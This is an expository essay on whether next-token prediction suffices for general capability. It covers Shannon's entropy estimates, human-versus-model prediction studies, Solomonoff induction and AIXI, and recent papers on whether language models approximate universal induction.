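Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when guessers could see the previous 100 letters. He had only a hundred samples for each context length and warned of considerable sampling error. Later estimates tended to fall near or above the top of this range. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits from a study in which people gambled on the next letter, and 1.46 from a compression program.

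Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played Shannon's game with language models instead of people. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses on web text fell within his bounds on the entropy. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at about that point, but the losses kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context in the study. The loss seemed to level off only on poetry. A model's loss is only an upper limit on the entropy, so we can't tell from these results how much of the remaining loss is noise and how much is structure that the models have missed.

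### People against small models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that models had surpassed people at Shannon's game even though the models were still very limited. A predictor can therefore outperform people at the game without being as capable as a person.

Shlegeris and colleagues had sixty people guess passages from web pages one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. The participants got 29 percent of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56 percent, and a model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. People may have been at a disadvantage because they didn't know how the models divide text into tokens. When the researchers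 counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably but didn't close.

Language models learn to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to guess the likeliest one, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. Participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, and estimated the probability that each was the real one. People again predicted worse than the small GPT-2. This evidence is weaker, because many people are bad at estimating probabilities, participants could choose from only 11 probability levels, and some found the scoring confusing.

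GPT-2 writes less coherently than most adults. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and account for features of a text that don't affect how well it reads. A great deal of general knowledge, such as how common various rare names are, also helps in predicting web pages. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats this knowledge as a possible confounder and adds that a model could predict better than people and still plan badly.

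So "well enough" in the sufficiency argument can't mean "as well as people do", because a model with 125 million parameters beats people at prediction and lacks human-level general ability. This doesn't refute the claim about a perfect predictor, but it shows that two predictors can reach similar scores by being good at different things. A person may work out who committed the murder but lose more bits on names and punctuation than that insight saves.

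### Where the loss lies

Solving the murder in a mystery novel barely changes a model's average loss. If one token in 10,000 needs real reasoning, and that reasoning saves 3 bits, the average loss falls by only 0.0003 bits per token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss equivalent to about 3.7 bits per token for a language model, so the saving would be less than 0.01% of the loss. Measurements by Shlegeris and colleagues imply that going from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 6 billion lowered the loss by about 0.4 bits per token, over 1,000 times as much. Tokens that need reasoning would therefore have little effect on the average even if they were ten times as common.

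This could mean that a model learns to reason last, after it has made all the easier gains in spelling, stock phrases and names. The loss would then have to fall almost to the entropy of the text before the model reasoned well, and getting there might take a prohibitive amount of compute.

Once a model predicts easy tokens such as commas about as well as possible, its loss can fall further only if it improves on harder ones. A tiny drop in loss at that stage might therefore mean a large gain in ability.

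The small average saving also adds up over a large corpus. A trillion tokens of text would contain 100 million of the tokens that need reasoning, and solving them would save 300 million bits. In a two-part code, that would offset the storage of about 19 million extra parameters at 2 bytes each. A general method that solves many kinds of problem would use those parameters better than memorizing each answer separately. This favours the hopeful reading, but only as an argument about what the shortest code would contain. Training adjusts parameters a little at a time and may never find that code.

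Measurements on individual tokens confirm that the easy patterns run out. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stays roughly level, drops within a fairly short stretch of training, and levels off again. Many of these drops happen early and progressively fewer happen later, and they add up to the smooth curve of the overall loss. *Rho-1* (2024) followed a model with about a billion parameters as it continued training on mathematical web pages. The loss stayed low for 51 percent of tokens, fell noticeably for only 26 percent, and rose for 12 percent.

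It's less clear what the later gains consist of. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models predicted better when they began training with smaller random parameters. The advantage was greatest on fairly difficult tokens that depend on combining information from earlier in the text. It was smaller on the hardest tokens, which were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions from short contexts came close to their final quality early in training, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly.

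These results suggest that later gains come disproportionately from tokens that depend on context, but predicting those tokens doesn't necessarily require reasoning. A model may learn a token late because it depends on an obscure fact, such as where a minor footballer was born, and there are a vast number of such facts. None of these studies measures how much of the late improvement comes from reasoning and how much from trivia, so the view that it reflects reasoning is plausible but unproven.

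### Different sources of the same text

A predictor needs to represent a difference between two situations only if the difference affects what people go on to write. Suppose one person repeatedly flips a fair coin, writing H for heads and T for tails. Another repeatedly draws a card from a full, shuffled deck, writes H for red or T for black, and puts the card back. Their pages follow the same probabilities, so a perfect predictor of the pages would learn nothing about which person had the coin. In general, if two sources give every text the same probability, every model has the same expected loss on both.

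Predicting human writing requires only knowledge that affects what people write, but this covers a lot, because people write about nearly everything they notice. If a person can explain in writing something that a model has failed to understand about the world, then the model has also failed to predict some possible piece of writing. Prediction is least likely to require knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright.

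The computer scientist Sergey Levine raises a different objection, about how models acquire knowledge. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), he suggests that people learn about the world by observing it, while language models observe the products of human minds and copy how those minds work, which he describes as an extremely indirect way of scanning brains. In his view, this explains why models that learn to predict video have not yielded the same results as language models. Video models have to form their own concepts instead of copying ones that people have already formed.

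Others have reached similar conclusions. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality. Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* presents the view of the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues that such models, unlike children, are poorly suited to working out the structure of a new and changing world from raw data. By contrast, Quanta Magazine describes an MIT team's hypothesis that language and vision models are coming to represent things in similar ways because both kinds of data come from the same world.

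Levine's account is compatible with much of the modelling step, since copying how people think is one way of modelling them. It also probably doesn't fit all text equally well. A tide table contains very little human thought to copy, and a model that predicts the next entry has learned a regularity in the tides. A philosophical essay consists mostly of human thought, so the most efficient way to predict its next sentence may well be to reproduce the author's reasoning.

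The account is a bigger problem for the conclusion of the sufficiency argument. A model that has copied what people worked out might lack the ability they used to work it out, and would then do badly on subjects people have written little about. How serious this is depends on how much of human learning is written down. Most published writing gives only the finished result, but laboratory notebooks, bug reports and forum threads also show people making mistakes and finding out why. To predict those well, a model has to follow how the writers changed their minds.

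## Universal induction, the theoretical ideal of a predictor

Nobody can build a perfect predictor of text, but a mathematical theory from the 1960s describes something close to one. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, considered a learner that has unlimited time to compute and doesn't know in advance where its data comes from. He proposed that it should predict with every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and give shorter programs more weight. This method is now called Solomonoff induction. The 1964 paper contains few rigorous results, and Solomonoff didn't publish a proof of how quickly the predictions improve until 1978.

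### Predicting with every program

The theory starts from a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print s:

K(s) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = s }

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings.

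Solomonoff's prior is the probability that U prints something beginning with s when its program consists of coin flips. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(s) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with s. (To avoid double counting, it leaves out any program that only adds bits to the end of a shorter one that already qualifies.) This is the same construction that turned a compressor into a predictor, with a universal computer as the decompressor. The probability that the next bit is 1 is

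M(s1) / (M(s0) + M(s1))

Suppose the data so far is 01010101 and only three programs fit it. On a real machine, infinitely many programs would fit, and the program lengths in this example are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Copy the rest of the program to the output | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1/4,096 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
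| Print 01 four times, then 1 forever | 15 | 1/32,768 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is (32 + 4)/41, or 88 percent. After only two symbols, the probability was 53 percent, because the copying program outweighed the alternating program 16 to 1. The copying program stores the data itself, so it needs one more bit for every new symbol, which halves its weight each time. A program that uses a pattern therefore outweighs the copying program once the pattern saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

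If the ninth symbol is 0, it rules out the program that switches to ones, and the probability that the alternation continues rises to 94 percent. If it's 1, it rules out the alternating program instead, and the probability of another 1 is 60 percent.

### The convergence theorem

Now suppose that the data comes from a source μ that may involve chance but is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff's prior includes μ among its possible explanations, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). For every string s, therefore,

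M(s) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(s)

up to a constant factor that depends on U. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of the true source by at most K(μ) bits, however long the data gets.

At each step, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of a 1 is at most half the expected excess loss, measured with natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2 of these units. Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's theorem, which Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives in this way:

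expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ)

again up to a constant that depends on U.

For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347. The expected number of predictions that are off by 10 percentage points or more is therefore at most 34,700, even if the data never ends. Over a million predictions, the root-mean-square error is less than 2 percentage points.

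Hutter also bounds the number of errors. Suppose that one guesser knows the true probabilities of the 1,000-bit source, another uses Solomonoff's, and each picks its next bit at random according to its probabilities. If the informed guesser makes 100,000 errors on average, the other makes at most about 12,500 more. If the informed guesser makes 10 million, the other makes at most about 118,000 more, or 1.2 percent. On a deterministic sequence, the informed guesser makes no errors and the Solomonoff guesser makes finitely many.

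### Why the theorem supports the sufficiency argument

This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the sufficiency argument because it assumes little. The learner doesn't need to start with any knowledge of grammar, physics or psychology. If some program can calculate the right probabilities for human writing, Solomonoff's predictor approaches those probabilities given enough of it. Its predictions must then reflect whatever facts about people and the world affect the text.

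Unlimited computing power also removes the difficulty with Mazor and colleagues' pseudorandom source, which stretches a 1,000-bit seed to 2,000 bits. Solomonoff's predictor can in effect try every seed. After about 1,000 bits of output, very few seeds still fit, so it can predict most of the remaining bits.

The assumption that the source is computable may be false. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature isn't, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". But a version of the guarantee holds without that assumption. On any sequence, the total loss of a predictor that mixes all computable predictors exceeds that of any one of them by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the weight the mixture initially gave that predictor. If a text predictor starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000,000),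 the mixture's total loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than a billion bits.

The theorem supports the perfect-predictor claim by showing that data alone can be enough for nearly perfect prediction. It doesn't show that the predictor has found the true explanation, since different processes, such as coin flips and card draws, can produce data with the same probabilities. It also isn't about actual networks, so it can't support the attainment step.

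### AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor watches a sequence and never acts. In 2000, Hutter extended it to an agent called AIXI, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define in terms of repeated cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action aₜ, then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of each series of percepts for each series of actions. AIXI mixes all the environments that a program can describe:

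ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ)

A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect under ξ, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. To choose an action, it has to consider every possible sequence of alternating future actions and percepts. After each percept, it gives more weight to the environments that assigned that percept a higher probability.

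Even in the ideal theory, prediction is only one component of an agent. AIXI also needs rewards to define which outcomes are good, and planning to find the actions that lead to them. A perfect weather forecast isn't enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the decision also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

Acting also limits what an agent learns. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent that never opens a certain door could predict everything that happens to it without knowing what is behind the door.

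Solomonoff's theorem guarantees accurate probabilities for the next symbol, but nothing about the rewards of an agent that uses them. A supporter of the sufficiency argument can reply that a predictor of human writing has to model planning too, because that writing is full of plans, goals and reports of what happened when people tried things. That seems right, but it depends on the content of human text and doesn't follow from the theorem.

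### Choosing the reference machine

All of these quantities depend on the universal computer U, called the reference machine. Any universal computer can run another's programs once it has a translator, so changing machines changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translator. This is the invariance theorem.

But the translator can be very long. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a string of ten zeros. On a natural machine, the shortest program that fits it might print zeros forever. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program that prints ten zeros and then ones is shorter, so the predictor assigns a higher probability to 1 than to 0 as the next digit. For any finite string and any continuation of it, someone can design a machine that makes the predictor favor that continuation.

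A bad machine does limited damage to prediction. Suppose that in the earlier example the program that switches to ones took 5 bits instead of 15. The probability that the alternation continues would fall from 88 percent to about 3 percent. When the next 0 arrived, the predictor would lose about 5 bits, but that 0 would rule out the program, and the probability of alternation would rise to 94 percent for the next prediction.

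Solomonoff first saw the dependence on the reference machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. By the time of *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009), he had changed his mind. He argued that nobody can predict without prior information and that the reference machine is the place to put it, for example by giving short names to concepts that have been useful before. He compared an "objective" machine to a doctor who goes strictly by the book. Such a doctor might be easier to defend in court, but Solomonoff preferred one who uses his own experience with patients.

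*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) develops a similar defence. It ties the machine to an "information vantage point", meaning the information easily accessible to the learner, and proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. This answers the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary well, but it also means the predictor's early success depends on what somebody built into the machine, and the theory doesn't specify what that should be.

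*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient predictor on average over all computable environments. This doesn't settle which universal machine to use, because the average uses the prior's own weights, and any Bayesian mixture does best on average under its own weights.

### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

No invariance theorem holds for AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine makes AIXI follow that policy almost indefinitely.

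Leike and Hutter's main construction is the "dogmatic prior". For a given policy π, it includes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives it zero reward forever after its first deviation. They call this "hell". The dogmatic prior gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. The two make identical predictions for an agent that follows π, so nothing the agent experiences while following π can change their relative weights.

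With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 percent to hell. The highest possible value is 1, so deviating from π is worth less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.01, and never gathers the evidence that would show the threat is empty.

On any sequence, a pure predictor with the same prior would lose fewer than 8 bits more than one that used ξ. The error in the prior is trivial for a predictor, because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, but permanent for an agent, which receives only the results of its own actions.

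The construction can even make AIXI bad at prediction. Suppose that it earns a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and that π gets every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI will follow π and score 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. (If it cared only about the next reward, the threat of hell would have no effect and it would predict well.)

Another example, the "indifference prior", uses a machine that scrambles the agent's actions. An AIXI with a lifetime of m steps calculates that its actions have no effect on what it receives during those steps, so it rates every policy equally. These results also show that the Legg–Hutter measure, which scores intelligence using the same weights, depends on the choice of machine.

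Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural, and nobody would choose either by accident. But they add that no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but one would still have to choose the standard.

A more promising remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent will sometimes test the threat of hell. But exploring can also do harm, since some threats are real. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an exploring agent with a guarantee of eventual success, has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

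### What the bound says about a finite amount of text

The theorem limits the total error over unlimited data, but this limit can be large compared with the data anyone has. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors, so the first m predictions could all be wrong.

Suppose that the shortest program with the right probabilities for human writing takes up a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. (Nobody knows the real figure.) Over 10 trillion tokens, the ideal predictor's excess loss would be at most 8 billion bits, or 0.0008 bits per token. If reasoning saves 3 bits on one token in 10,000, as in the earlier example, it saves only 3 billion bits over the same text, so a predictor could miss the entire saving and stay within the bound. The bound would rule this out only after about 27 trillion tokens. Solomonoff's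 predictor would probably learn to reason much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The bound also allows errors to cluster. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, imagines asking a system questions about algebra until its errors are small, then suddenly asking about linguistics. Nobody would expect the errors to stay small, but the theorem still holds. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, and the bound allows more error for longer descriptions. A low average error on algebra therefore does not guarantee a low error on linguistics.

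### Incomputability and time-bounded versions

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. The calculation requires determining what every program eventually prints. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all.

Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable, as Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit on every symbol, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence is computable, since a program can run the predictor and choose each bit, so Solomonoff's predictor would learn it.

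Solomonoff called this kind of incomputability benign. In practice, he argued, people can search for as long as time allows, keep the set of models with the largest total weight, and estimate future errors by testing on held-out data. They never know how close they are to the ideal, but they rarely need to know. He even considered incomputability desirable, because any computable method will never find some patterns, whereas a search that continues long enough will find any pattern.

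Sterkenburg replies that an approximation that stops at a fixed limit loses the one property that made the ideal special: it eventually succeeds on every computable source. He adds that "approximates Solomonoff induction" means very little by itself, since every computable predictor qualifies under some choice of machine and limits. Neth argues that defenders can't answer both main objections at once. Defenders say the choice of machine doesn't matter because different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulates, and incomputability doesn't matter because computable approximations exist. But computable approximations don't always converge with one another.

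Hutter also proposed a time-bounded agent, AIXItl, which considers only policies whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. These limits make it computable, but it remains vulnerable to bad priors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action at all.

For prediction, a weaker version of the guarantee still holds under time limits. A mixture of all predictors that are at most 300 bits long and answer within a second is computable, and its total log loss is at most 300 bits more than that of the best predictor in the mixture. Sterkenburg thinks that advice to use such mixtures amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. The larger obstacle is computation, since the mixture contains about 10^90 predictors, even though 300 bits can hold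 only about 37 characters of text. Training a neural network avoids searching through them all by gradually improving a single set of parameters, but Solomonoff's theorem doesn't cover the resulting predictor.

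## Whether language models approximate universal induction

If a trained network came close to Solomonoff's predictor, some version of his guarantee would apply to it, and a theorem would support the attainment step. Sutskever gave a reason to hope for this in "An Observation on Generalization", a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. A LessWrong post, *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, transcribes the talk.

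### Compressing two files together

Sutskever began by asking why unsupervised learning works. Unsupervised learning, which includes pretraining, is learning from data without labelled answers. For supervised learning, where every example comes with its answer, a theorem shows that a model that makes few errors on its training examples will make few on new ones, provided that the new ones come from the same source and the model has fewer degrees of freedom than there are examples. Unsupervised learning has no such theorem. Training may minimize the loss on web text, for instance, when the developers want a model that can tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. It isn't obvious why minimizing that loss should help the model classify reviews.

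His answer involves two files. X holds the unlabelled data and Y holds the data for the task. A good enough compressor C, given both files joined together, will use patterns in X to compress Y, so

|C(XY)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

The difference between the two sides is the structure the files share. Suppose X and Y compress to 10,000,000 and 8,000 bits separately, but to 10,003,000 bits when joined. Compressing Y with X then saves 5,000 bits. Sutskever defined regret as the help from X that a compressor failed to use, and said that with low regret, "no one could have done better than me".

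The ideal compressor in this sense is the shortest program that outputs the data. For any other compressor C,

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + K(C) + constant

because one way to output X is to run C's decompressor on C's output. (K(C) is the length of the shortest program that implements C.) The shortest program that outputs Y when it can consult X therefore gets as much help from X as anyone could, up to the cost of describing a rival method. Nobody had a good way to let a network consult an enormous dataset while it compressed another, but Sutskever pointed out that compressing the joined file works about as well.

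All of this mathematics describes an ideal that no computer can run. Sutskever's analogy puts a neural network in place of that ideal. A network with many layers is a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps, its parameters are the program, and training searches through the possible programs. He called the result a "miniature Kolmogorov compressor". By the same reasoning, he said new network designs seldom help much because the old design can usually simulate the new one. The transformer was an exception because earlier recurrent networks had to fit all their earlier input into a small memory.

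The theorem holds because the ideal compressor considers every program, whereas training follows one path from a random starting point. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* reports that a questioner at the talk raised a related difference: the order of the data affects what a network learns but doesn't matter for Kolmogorov complexity. Training can fall far short of the ideal compressor. A very short program generates the output of Mazor and colleagues' pseudorandom source, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient training method can reliably find that program.

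### Networks trained on random programs

Running random programs produces approximate samples from Solomonoff's prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences.

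Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that a network trained on data sampled in this way converges to Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on program length and running time rise and the number of samples grows, provided the network always reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes that the network can represent that predictor and that training will find it, assumptions they call unrealistic.

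To see how closely real networks approximate universal induction, researchers first tested them on a simpler source, binary sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of recent ones. The best possible predictor for this source is known, and the largest transformer matched it. So did the largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Ordinary training can therefore produce a network that predicts like a weighted mixture of many hypotheses, at least when the hypotheses are this simple.

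The ideal loss on the random programs can't be computed, so the networks' losses were compared with an upper limit on it, calculated from the prior probability of the program that printed each sequence. All the networks had losses below this limit, even though they never saw the programs. But many other programs print the same sequence, so the ideal loss could be well below the limit, and the comparison doesn't show how far above the ideal the networks remained.

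Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The networks did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as any in training. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that this may be due to how the networks numbered positions, since none above 256 appeared in training.

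These experiments show that networks can learn something like universal prediction from data designed to teach it, whereas language models learn from human writing. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider human writing an advantage for practical purposes, because random programs rarely produce anything resembling a task that people care about. They add that one could see language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they didn't test any language models.

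### Two arguments that language models already do it

Young and Witbrock propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of prediction. They point out that transformers can in principle carry out any computation. They also cite evidence that a large network with random parameters contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, do nearly as well as the whole network. Training might then work somewhat like Solomonoff induction, starting with a huge collection of programs and giving more weight to those that fit the data.

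That evidence is thin, because finding a useful subnetwork for one task doesn't show that the network holds every program or that training favours the short ones. Young and Witbrock discuss several problems themselves. Networks do worse on tasks that require more elaborate kinds of memory. The numbers inside a network have limited precision, which limits how much it can store. A network made by averaging the parameters of many others would also have to track all their programs' states in the same neurons. As a fallback, they suggest that transformers may be mixtures of simpler machines with a fixed number of states. This seems more plausible, but such a mixture would lack the universality that made Solomonoff's predictor interesting.

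Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make a stronger claim. They say they have proved that minimizing a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior and that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction. Their construction turns a trained model into a family of programs. To output a text x, a program contains the arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed s with which the model continues the text. Adding up the weights of these programs gives

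M̄(x) = Σₛ 2^(−length of the program for x and s)

Solomonoff's M(x) sums over these programs and all others whose output begins with x, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). A lower loss shortens the arithmetic code, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).

Raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily bring it close to the quantity it bounds. A program of a few thousand bits can print the first million binary digits of π, so M gives them a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus a few thousand. A model that gives each digit a probability of 1/2 needs a million bits to encode them. If training cut this to 900,000, M̄ would rise by a factor of 2^100,000 and still be far below M.

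The result about next-token prediction assumes that M̄ is close enough to M for both to give the same next-token probabilities. Wan and Mei write this as an approximation and don't prove it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) says that the assumption is explicit in a later version of the proof.

Another weakness is that Wan and Mei build the trained model into the reference machine, so the programs don't have to include its parameters. On an ordinary machine, a model the size of Chinchilla would add over a trillion bits to every program. Any computable predictor can be built into a machine this way, even one that gives every token the same probability. The construction therefore can't distinguish a good approximation from a useless one, which is close to Sterkenburg's objection to such claims.

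Wan and Mei also used their theory to choose examples for prompts. Examples on which a model had been unsure improved its text classification more than examples on which it had been confident. Hard examples could help simply because they give the model more information, even if the theory suggested the method.

### What training on loss aims at

Zenil and colleagues argue that a language model's training objective does not require Solomonoff induction. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match P, the distribution of its training data, and the objective includes no step for listing programs or giving short ones more weight. More computing power brings the model closer to P but does not change P. In the DeepMind experiments, the preference for short programs came from the data, because the researchers had generated the data with random programs.

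This is correct, and more modest than the paper's title. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn to weight programs by length, and claim only that a low loss doesn't guarantee it. This weighting may not matter for predicting text from the training distribution P, because Solomonoff's predictor also converges to P if P is computable. The two predictors differ when data is limited, and on text so unlike the training data that P gives almost no information about it. A preference for short explanations would help most there, and predicting Sutskever's imaginary genius is a case of this kind.

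Training on varied data does produce a different kind of mixture. If each document comes from one of many sources, the predictor with the lowest loss is a mixture of the sources, each weighted by how often it occurs. Li and Teng (2026) start from this result in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. It gives the ideal mixture a guarantee much like Solomonoff's. For example, a source that supplies one document in a million has a weight of about 2^(−20), so the mixture's loss on each document from that source is at most about 20 bits higher than the loss of a predictor that knew the source from the start.

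Real networks only approach the lowest possible loss, and Li and Teng show that the guarantee can therefore fail for rare sources. Suppose that one sequence in a million starts with a certain opening, after which the next 10,000 binary symbols follow a fixed pattern. Replacing the ideal predictor's predictions for those symbols with coin flips raises the loss by at most about 10,000 bits when the opening occurs. The average loss rises by only about 0.01 bits per sequence, even though the predictor no longer captures the pattern at all.

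The extra error stays small when averaged over sources in proportion to their frequency, but it can still be large on a rare source. For example, if sequences with a particular opening made up 1 percent of the training data, replacing one prediction in each of them with a coin flip could add only 0.01 bits to the average error. That would explain how a model can do well on broad benchmarks and fail badly on something unusual. Li and Teng recommend adding more data from rare but important sources.

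### Twenty-six models and three digits

Zenil and colleagues also measured whether existing language models behave like a mixture weighted by program length. They chose 177,591 simple programs, few enough for a computer to calculate the correct mixture. Each program prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a single digit or a block of up to five digits, and the rest calculate each digit from the previous one or two.

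For comparison, they used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code (KT), a standard method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far, ignoring order. A mixture that gives KT a weight of 0.10 needs at most log₂(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits more than KT to encode any sequence. Their reference mixture needed at most 3.316 bits more.

They then gave digits to 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next digit. After 24 digits, every model was more than 3.32 bits behind KT on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128.

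The limit of 3.32 bits comes from giving KT a weight of 0.10. With a weight of one in a million, the limit would be 20 bits, and Solomonoff's own prior might well give KT even less weight. The 4.5-bit result is therefore only weak evidence against the best model. A low weight is a less plausible explanation for the largest gaps. Guessing uniformly among three digits loses 38 bits over 24 digits, so a model that is 128 bits behind KT has lost at least 90 bits more than a uniform guesser and must have been confidently wrong many times.

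Whether the gap stops growing matters more, because the gap has a limit for any mixture that includes KT at a fixed weight. Over 256 digits, the gaps of the three best models settled at between about 7 and 13 bits, while those of three weaker models kept growing. Even for those three, the average gap per digit was falling.

The other measurements are less informative. In 80 of 91 tests, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the models' predictions were some mixture of the 177,591 programs, but any model that allows for a stray digit would fail such a test. They found no reliable effect of model size. Larger models resembled the correct mixture more closely in one family and less closely in another, and putting spaces between the digits changed the results. The researchers also discarded any probability that a model assigned to tokens other than the three digits, which for one model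 was as much as 83 percent.

In a separate experiment, they gave several methods 16 bits from a simple rule and asked for the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits got 54 percent right, while a mixture of candidate rules that gave shorter rules more weight got 65 percent. A mixture that weighted all the candidates equally got 75 percent. The mixtures' advantage therefore seems to have come from including the right rule among the candidates, not from preferring short ones. We also can't infer much about a transformer pretrained on trillions of tokens from one that has seen only 16 bits.

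### How much depends on the answer

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wan and Mei show that a language model can supply some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture. Zenil and colleagues accept this but deny that a low loss makes the remaining programs negligible. Their measurements are evidence against the claim that today's small models already approximate Solomonoff induction in a useful sense, because several of these models lack the property that makes a universal mixture useful. Li and Teng's result gives a natural explanation for this, since bare strings of 0s, 1s and 2s are presumably rare in the training data.

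The measurements are much weaker evidence about frontier systems. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, and the researchers read its probabilities directly, without letting it reason or use tools. A coding agent could write a program that checks all 177,591 rules against 24 digits within seconds. Zenil and colleagues exclude systems such as Fable and Astra from their conclusion because these combine language models with explicit programs. Their result is therefore evidence about prediction by itself, and so mainly about the pretraining-only claim.

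The sufficiency argument can hold whether or not language models approximate universal induction. General capability requires a good model of people and the world, and a system could have one and still assign poor probabilities to meaningless digits. People would probably do badly on the test too, given how poorly they estimated probabilities in the study by Shlegeris and colleagues.

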